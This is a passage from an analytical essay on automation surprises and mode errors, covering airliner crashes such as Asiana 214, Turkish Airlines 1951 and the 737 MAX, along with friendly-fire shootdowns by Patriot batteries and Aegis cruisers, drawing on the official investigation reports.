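A China Airlines crew had the same problem at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, in an Airbus A300-600, a larger aircraft with a similar autopilot. The first officer, who was flying the approach by hand, accidentally selected go-around mode. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it. But the crew then engaged the autopilot with the mode still active, and the first officer pushed the column forward to return to the glideslope. The autopilot moved the stabiliser in the opposite direction, almost to its limit.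 When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The Nagoya captain had read the mode correctly, but mode awareness also includes knowing what the autopilot will do in that mode if a pilot pushes against it, and how to make it stop. The crew lacked that knowledge. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that let a firm push on the column disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft.

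### Asiana 214: an autothrottle on hold

The pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 survived their accident and could explain what they had been thinking. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The airport's radio glideslope was out of service, so they had to judge the descent by eye and from their instruments. The pilot flying was a captain in training, with 9,684 flying hours but only 33.5 hours of airline service on the 777. The supervising captain was flying as an instructor for the first time. A controller asked them to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and they ended up well above the proper descent path.

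*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) uses the official report to reconstruct what followed. To lose height faster, the pilot flying selected Flight Level Change. In this mode, the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle supplies the thrust to reach the selected altitude. The crew had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet for a possible go-around. The aircraft was below this, so the automation started a climb.

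| Pilots' action | Response of the automation | Is the automation controlling speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Select Flight Level Change | Raises the nose and adds thrust to climb to 3,000 feet | Yes, with the nose |
| Disconnect the autopilot and pull the thrust levers back to idle | Autothrottle changes to Hold and leaves the levers where they are | No |
| Select a target speed of 137 knots | Autothrottle stays in Hold | No |

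The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain the selected speed. Other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings. The flight mode annunciator showed the change to Hold, but the two pilots and the relief first officer sitting behind them did not notice it. Boeing included the mode so that pilots could change thrust temporarily by moving the levers. Roger Cox, an investigator on the case, explained that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle first.

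At 500 feet, the indications the pilots were likely to check first looked good: the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots and only slightly above the proper path. But both values were changing fast. The engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. It was 1.3 nautical miles from the runway, little more than half a minute away.

As the aircraft sank below the path, the instructor said, "It's low." The pilot flying pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. A warning sounded at 120 knots, and the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, began at 103 knots and 39 feet. Seconds later the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

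The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists crew errors as the probable cause of the crash. The crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, did not monitor airspeed closely enough and abandoned the landing too late. Contributing factors included fatigue, weak supervision and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

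The autothrottle's logic was obscure. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit, on visual approaches, of switching off both flight directors and then turning one back on. If both are off at the same time and the autopilot is disconnected, the autothrottle returns to its speed mode, which would have held 137 knots on this flight. This crew switched off each flight director, but never had both off together. According to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB investigator's presentation, Boeing's operating and training manuals for the 777 did not mention that switching both off had this effect.

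The low-speed warning also worked as designed, but Boeing had designed it to prevent stalls in cruise. On approach, an aircraft has little height in which to regain speed by descending, and engines at idle take several seconds to deliver full power. The investigators therefore asked for an alert that takes height and engine response into account. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained speed even in Hold. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the accident.

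### Turkish Airlines 1951: a false height

Unlike the Asiana automation, which had accurate data, the autothrottle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 acted on a false height during an approach to Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. It switched to its landing mode at about 2,000 feet. The Dutch Safety Board, in *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), traced this to the left radio altimeter, which measures height by timing radio signals reflected from the ground and was giving a height of minus 8 feet.

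The altimeter's computer labels each reading as usable or unusable, and it labelled this one usable. The 737 has a second radio altimeter on the right, but the autothrottle switches to it only if the left one reports a fault. The Board called this arrangement a relic of the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side of the cockpit.

*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Board, set out the conditions under which the autothrottle closes the throttles before touchdown: the aircraft must be close to the ground, its flaps must be well extended, and the autopilot must no longer be holding an altitude. The false reading met the first condition, and the crew's preparations for landing met the second. The controller had lined the aircraft up close to the runway without clearing it to descend, which left it above the glideslope.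 The third condition was met when the crew selected Vertical Speed to descend to the glideslope and the autopilot stopped holding 2,000 feet. The autothrottle then moved the thrust levers to idle.

The pilots knew something was wrong with the left altimeter. A false landing-gear warning had sounded several times, the captain had said "radio altimeter", and a third pilot, on board because the first officer was in training, had mentioned the failure. But the right autopilot was flying the aircraft using data from the right altimeter. The pilots could not have learned from their manuals or training that the autothrottle still used the left one. Dekker concluded that they probably thought they had isolated the fault. This is an inference from the recordings, the cockpit settings and the manuals, because all three pilots died.

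The annunciator showed RETARD instead of the usual indication that the autothrottle was maintaining the selected speed. Two modes share this label. In the descent mode, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to idle and can later resume control of the speed. In the touchdown mode, it holds the levers at idle and pulls them back if a pilot pushes them forward. The crew wanted to descend and slow down, so idle thrust looked right.

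| Approximate time after starting down | What happened | What the pilots could see |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Autothrottle enters the touchdown mode | RETARD on both displays |
| 60 seconds | Crew selects landing flaps, and thrust should normally rise | Thrust levers stay at idle |
| 75 seconds | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots, at 750 feet | A falling figure on the speed display |
| 85 seconds | Autopilot raises the nose to stay on the glideslope | An unusually high nose on the artificial horizon |
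| 90 seconds | Speed reaches 126 knots | The frame around the speed turns amber and flashes |
| 100 seconds | Speed is 107 knots, at 460 feet | The control column shakes |

For the first 75 seconds, the aircraft did what the crew expected. After that, the pilots had to notice that the thrust had not come back up. Dekker argued that people find it very hard to notice when something fails to happen, especially when they have no reason to expect the failure. The pilots were also reading the landing checklist, which included nine seconds of trying to arm the speed brakes, and the third pilot was dealing with the cabin crew.

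When the column shook, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The crew disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning but did not apply full thrust until six seconds later. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

The Board called the event an automation surprise but also held that the crew should have abandoned the approach. The airline's rules required a go-around unless the aircraft was stable at 1,000 feet, with the checklist complete and suitable thrust set. The Board also concluded that a prompt and correct response to the stall warning would have let the aircraft keep flying normally.

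In 2004, before the Amsterdam crash, Boeing's safety review board discussed two flights on which the same mode had engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, it decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. After the crash, Boeing told crews to monitor their speed and modes carefully. Dekker objected that this amounted to telling pilots to stare harder at the machine, and that a single failed altimeter could still cause the same sequence. Boeing was also preparing software that compared the two altimeters, but it did not suit every 737 of that generation, and the Dutch Safety Board found that such comparisons did not fully eliminate the problem.

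### Air France 447: an abrupt handover

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The computers detected that the airspeed readings were unreliable because they no longer agreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. On the Turkish aircraft, by contrast, the automation had used false data.

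The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning later stopped because the measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

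French investigators pointed to the crew's startled reaction, their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and displays that did not clearly show the speed failure. The automation had worked as designed, and the crew could see that it had disconnected, but the state of the aircraft they had to take over surprised them.

### The 737 MAX: a function left out of the manual

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed its handling when the nose was high. To compensate, it added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically turns the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019), a pilot's account of the first 737 MAX crash, describes MCAS as a way to avoid a new type certificate and extra pilot training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

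MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the nose that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If that sensor gave too high an angle, MCAS turned the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which turns the stabiliser back. But if the sensor still gave a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS acted again. A faulty sensor could keep this cycle going indefinitely. Two full activations with no correction between them turned the stabiliser by a total of 5 degrees.

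On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a faulty left angle-of-attack sensor. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall. The crew also received alerts that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed, but nothing identified MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors did not work on this aircraft because Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display.

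Once the flaps were up, the nose began to drop. The captain used the trim switch more than 20 times to raise it, while the first officer searched the handbook for a procedure that fitted the speed readings. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections did not fully reverse the nose-down movement. The aircraft dived into the sea within 13 minutes of take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

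*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found that the aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight. That crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off electric power to the stabiliser and completed the flight. But the pilots' written account of the defect was incomplete, and engineers did not fix it.

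AirlineRatings, in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, quoted the investigators' findings on how Boeing had judged the danger of an MCAS failure. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and so classed the failure as "major", a category well short of catastrophic. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had also not considered what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. American investigators added in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the moving stabiliser but not the false stall warning and other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. The test pilots therefore had a much easier problem to diagnose.

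The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and American regulators told airlines that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause the nose to pitch down, and instructed pilots to stop it by cutting off power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor failed shortly after flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut off the power, but the engines were still near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the pilots to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They apparently restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

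Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report did not adequately cover the crew's handling of speed and thrust. The crash shows that disclosing the hazard was not enough, because a crew that knew about it and began the prescribed procedure could still lose control within minutes.

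Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the United States allowed it back into service in November 2020. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column. These changes depend less on pilots diagnosing a fault quickly than Boeing's response to the Amsterdam crash did.

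### A malfunction without a misunderstanding

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in cruise, and the autopilot remained engaged throughout. Several passengers were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that move the control surfaces, and European regulators said a malfunction of that computer may have contributed to the event.

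The JetBlue event surprised the pilots, but it differs from the other cases because the computer apparently produced a command that its rules did not call for. A better mental model would not have helped the crew to anticipate it, and there was no mode to misread. In the Turkish case, the autothrottle followed its rules using a false height, so a pilot who knew the rules and that height could have predicted what it would do.

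The remedy was also simpler, because engineers can replace software that corrupts its data without first establishing what pilots know or how quickly they react. On 28 November 2025, European regulators ordered airlines to modify the affected aircraft before they next carried passengers. Most of the roughly 6,000 aircraft involved needed only a return to earlier software, which took a few hours, but some older ones needed new hardware. Airlines completed most of the work within days.

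### What accident reports can establish

Accident investigations are best at explaining how a failure happened. Flight recorders give the order of events to within about a second, and investigators can test an explanation against the logic of the aircraft's systems. The Dutch and American reports leave little doubt about how each autothrottle stopped protecting the speed.

A controller's instruction had left both the Amsterdam and San Francisco crews too high. In both cases, idle thrust was briefly appropriate but continued for too long. Trippe and Mauro found a similar trigger in reports from airline pilots. Of the 140 surprises that began with a pilot's mistaken action, 73 occurred when the crew had been trying to comply with a controller.

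Accidents are a poor basis for estimating how often automation surprises pilots or how often a surprise turns dangerous, because investigators rarely study flights on which a crew corrected the same problem. The Turkish aircraft is an exception because its records cover earlier flights. They contained 148 false radio heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, and pilots had reported only a few of them. The crash recorder held data from the nine flights before the accident, and on two of these the autothrottle had entered the touchdown mode too early. Those crews landed safely and did not report the fault, either because they could not reproduce it on the ground or because it did not recur on the return flight.

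This under-reporting affected Boeing's estimates. In 2008, Boeing received 15 reports of false radio heights that affected the automatic flight system, yet it estimated that there had been 456 cases of a false height without a failure warning. Dividing the number of cases by total flying time also makes the danger on approach look much smaller than it is, because the early throttle closure can happen only in that phase, which takes up a few minutes of a flight lasting hours. The Dutch Safety Board suggested dividing by the time spent on approach instead.

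Accident reports also omit the crashes that automation prevented. Christopher Hart, who chaired the American inquiry into the Asiana crash, said that the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand, but also that "automation has made aviation safer" (*NTSB*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014). Both statements can be true, because an autothrottle may prevent many low-speed approaches and still make pilots less likely to notice the rare one it allows. To find the net effect, researchers would need to compare accident rates with and without the equipment, which a single investigation cannot do.

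The reports also don't usually measure how much each cause contributed. Cranfield University noted in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. The investigators defined a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The single sensor and the incomplete defect entry both meet that definition, but it gives no way to rank them.

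### Hindsight, design and skill

People who know how a flight ended can easily pick out the indications that mattered. Dekker distinguishes between data that were available, meaning physically present in the cockpit, and data that were observable to the crew, given their tasks, knowledge and interface. The word RETARD was available to the Turkish crew for well over a minute. They may not have been able to grasp its meaning, because the label did not distinguish between the two modes and their training gave them no reason to suspect the dangerous one. Dekker adds that saying what a crew should have done does not explain what it did.

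This warning about explanation is sound, but some judgements of a crew can still be fair. The airline had set its rule about stable approaches before the flight, and the captain could have applied it at 1,000 feet without knowing what would follow. The rule exists because pilots sometimes fail to notice a developing problem. However, pilots continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to a landing, according to industry statistics used in the Asiana investigation and cited by Lacagnina. The broken rule therefore helps to explain why a safeguard failed at Amsterdam, but not why this approach ended in a crash when so many others did not.

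The main conclusion of the Dutch report on the 2009 Turkish Airlines crash names the false height reading and the autothrottle's response, and also the crew's failure to monitor the speed, go around and recover correctly. It does not fully support either of two opposing criticisms of the report. Albright (2016), in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, complained that the investigators blamed Boeing and treated the crew almost as bystanders. Duvar English, in *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash*, reported the accusation that Dutch authorities had played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company.

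The MAX crashes revived the dispute. The chairman of the Indonesian investigators told reporters that "everything points back to the manufacturer", according to The Phnom Penh Post. Albright accepted that the design and its certification deserved scrutiny, but feared that blaming them would obscure the need for better pilot training. The strongest evidence that skill matters is that an earlier Lion Air crew faced the same fault and landed safely. But they had a third pilot to help, and one success does not show that most crews would manage. A design that only above-average crews can operate safely will fail with some other crews.

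The American report on Asiana 214 shows that the two explanations can both be true. The investigators recommended simpler automation and better training on it, as well as more flying by hand. Asiana encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the investigators thought that a pilot with more manual practice on the 777 would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power.

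When a manufacturer decides that a failure is tolerable because the crew will correct it, the safety case depends on the crew's reaction. Boeing's reviewers relied on such a reaction in 2004, when they judged that pilots would notice an early throttle closure, and again when they classified an MCAS failure. If ordinary crews do not react as assumed, the accident will look like pilot error or design error, depending on whether one examines the crew or the safety case. Engineers can check the assumption before an aircraft enters service by presenting the fault to ordinary airline crews without warning, along with all the alerts it would set off, and timing their responses.

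## Friendly-fire shootdowns by automated air defences

The US Army's Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had much the same job as the pilots in Boeing's safety cases. They had to notice when the machine was wrong and stop it, but with less time. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units engaged eleven targets in that campaign. Nine were ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died.

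John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. Much of the public evidence comes from him, because the Army's boards of inquiry produced classified reports. He had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral witness, but the warning also gives his account some weight because it came eleven years before the shootdowns.

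### A mode designed for nuclear war

In Patriot's automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew intervenes. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traced this mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace shared with friendly aircraft, so it is much more likely to misidentify an object.

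Early studies, including Hawley's own, found Patriot's automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning its rules could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The mode was also hard to supervise because operators could do little to influence an engagement except stop it. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Army crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each step. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army left the war confident in the system. It then reduced operators' training and put less experienced people at the consoles.

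### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Such a missile would have threatened the battery, so the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Hawley estimated that they had less than ten seconds to decide. British investigators later concluded that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, which removed a check that might have prevented the shootdown.

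This was automation bias more than mode error. Patriot reported a kind of threat the crew expected, so they had no reason to be surprised, and they accepted the wrong classification. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but operators' training did not cover this. A crew that knew about the weakness might have doubted the classification, although ten seconds would have left them very little time to act on that doubt.

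### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. No launcher could then fire until someone returned it to ready status.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fire if the crew authorises it |
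| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fire unless the crew intervenes |

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot's radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." As Hawley reconstructs it, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

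The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker detected the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

This is a textbook mode error. In semi-automatic mode, the order would have done what the director intended, because the crew would still have had to authorise the shot, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire. While the launchers were on standby, nothing reminded the director which mode was active, because they would not fire in either one. The driver in Heymann and Degani's example faced a similar problem, because the states of low gear looked alike.

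Hawley leaves open whether the director did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what that implied. Better briefing might fix the first problem, but people under pressure sometimes forget things they know well. Changing the controls addresses both. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how the Army eventually replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so that getting ready and opening fire are again separate actions.

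An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it concluded there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, which Patriot crews can do. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. Because the board's report is classified, outsiders cannot judge how clearly the displays presented that evidence or how many seconds the director had to use it.

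### Training and trust

Two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, and this 18 per cent rate prompted the Army to call in Hawley's laboratory. The rate was enough to show that the Army had a problem, but it is a poor estimate of Patriot's underlying error rate. If the engagements were independent, a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent would be statistically compatible with that result. The figure also leaves out the friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries safely.

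Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They concluded that the causes began years before the war.

The first cause was what they called undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out exactly what those tasks were or whether people could do them. They assumed that operators would make up for the system's errors in classifying tracks, but nobody tested the assumption. The second cause was misuse by the crews, who relied on the system too heavily. Hawley blamed this mainly on their training and on a culture that emphasised "reacting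 quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised set drills until they could perform them smoothly, and the Army took this as proof that they were ready for combat.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but Vane had asked for a broad explanation of how the Army got into this position, and the study did not try to measure how much each cause contributed. Better evidence came from a 2006 trial of new Patriot software. During preparations, Hawley's team warned that the test crews were completing their training events without reaching the required standard. In the trial, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent. This supports the team's point about training, but the crews' inadequate training also makes the trial a poor test of the software, because the results don't show how properly trained crews would have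 performed with it.

### What the Army changed

The most immediate change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed its specific permission for every shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. Hawley wrote that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the arrangement was not tested during the war. The Air Force still held the authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

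In November 2004, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control of engagements and training them on confusing scenarios that included surprises. The Army added oversight to the decisions that lead to a shot. Its instructors began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley thought the most important change was perhaps the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong.

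Training changed less. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School ran a demonstration course built on deliberate practice, in which expert operators coached crews through hard cases. The results were positive, and units could buy the equipment, but Armed Forces Journal records little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. At about that time, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley found that courses were still not much longer and that the Army still reassigned people before they became fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script.

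### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley still does not want to abolish automatic mode. In a saturation attack, when an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who approve or closely check every shot will fall behind, and some of the missiles will get through. Too little trust in the machine can then be as deadly as too much. Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles, and it engaged nine of them in 2003.

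Patriot is too useful to give up but not reliable enough to run unsupervised. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation, a phrase borrowed from the design researcher Donald Norman. The system needs a person to step in at critical moments, but someone who has watched it work correctly for hours is ill prepared to do so, as experiments on complacency also indicate. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

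Hawley argues that crews should learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. This is sensible for aircraft, which give a crew some time to ask questions, but it helps less against a fast missile or an aircraft that the system has mistaken for one. In those cases the important human decision comes earlier, when commanders choose the mode and the kinds of target the system may engage without approval. The case for automatic mode is strong during a saturation missile attack in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, but it was much weaker over Kuwait and Iraq in 2003, when there were few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

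### Vincennes and the Aegis cruisers

The Army's remedy included a larger command post for each Patriot battalion, because two people in a van could no longer manage the job. Hawley compared it to the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser equipped with Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles around a fleet and controls the weapons used against them. More people and screens give a commander more information, but crews in such rooms have also shot down the wrong aircraft.

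On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, but the ship's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing. Navy investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had misinterpreted its data. They suggested, however, that the large displays should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had relied on incorrect information from its system.

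Specialists in human factors discussed the Vincennes widely. Hawley later searched two decades of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found no mention of it.

### USS Gettysburg

The most fully documented recent case also involves an Aegis cruiser. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting Houthi forces in Yemen from the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December local time, Gettysburg fired at two of Truman's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to land on the carrier. The Navy released a redacted report of its investigation in December 2025.

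Two systems should have identified the jets. Friendly aircraft automatically transmit their position and identity over Link 16, a data link. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends a coded reply. Both systems had been unreliable on Gettysburg for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF display sometimes showed old data or left out replies to the most secure type of challenge. The sailors on watch that night did not know IFF was not working.

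Air Force Times drew on the 152-page report for the sequence of events. Times are in Universal Time, three hours behind local time.

| Time, 21 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 pm | The carrier group launches strikes on Yemen |
| About 6 pm to just after 9 pm | Link 16 is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike aircraft to defend the ships |
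| Before 11.25 pm | The jets return; Gettysburg's crew believes that all friendly aircraft have landed and labels two of them "unknown" |
| 11.25 to 11.26 pm | Gettysburg fires two missiles; a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| The next five minutes, nearly | The carrier group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

By then the crew had decided that the unknown aircraft were anti-ship cruise missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists other problems at the time: a change of watch in the combat information centre, a fault in the radar of the surveillance aircraft overhead, and a helicopter landing that forced the ship to reduce its own radar coverage.

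The two men in the first jet watched the missile rise and at first assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, seconds before it destroyed the aircraft. The crew of the second jet, which had just refuelled from the first, saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed about 100 feet away. Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

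### How much of it was surprise

Investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. To that extent the crew suffered an automation surprise, because they expected the equipment to identify friendly aircraft and learned only after firing that it had not. The failure was also hard to detect. A reply proves that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can mean either an enemy or a broken system, and a crew that trusts the system will suspect an enemy. The pilots of the Turkish airliner at Amsterdam similarly had no indication that a false height reading was controlling their thrust.

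Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave the equipment a larger role in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Eyer wrote that Aegis will not fire at an aircraft that has given a valid reply to the secure challenge, but that faulty software on Gettysburg was delaying some of these replies and other identification messages. According to Eyer, the Navy had delivered the software without telling the ship about the faults. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote months before the Navy published its report. But the Navy later confirmed an important part of the account, telling reporters that the IFF problem was in the software and affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failure contributed is therefore true only in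 a narrow sense.

The Navy mostly criticised people. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the carrier group and of "forceful backup", meaning speaking up insistently when a colleague is making a mistake. It does not mention the software. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two. Its crew had no part in planning that night's strikes, and many of the sailors on watch did not understand when or how the jets would return.

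Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent it, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Dekker's objection about the Turkish crash could also apply here, because the information was spread across several ships and no one person had all of it. Eyer wrote that someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

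Failures of training and cohesion probably explain more of the Gettysburg incident than automation surprise does. Equipment faults account for the label "unknown", but the crew then decided that the jets were hostile, even though the carrier's aircraft were returning and several of the crew knew the equipment was unreliable. A crew that had rehearsed the return plan, or had heard at the change of watch that IFF was down, would have had good reason to hesitate. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is a clearer case of automation surprise because the tactical director did not mean to fire, whereas Gettysburg's captain meant to fire but was wrong about the target.

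The software repairs and 15 training initiatives the Navy has since introduced address both kinds of cause. Repairing IFF removes one failure that gave crews no warning, but they will still need to know when another occurs. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) notes that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Hawley had found a similar problem among Patriot crews two decades earlier.

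### Kuwait and Minab

The evidence about more recent incidents is much thinner, and early reports can misclassify a case. On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. The US military's first statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. Many readers would have pictured a missile battery like Patriot.

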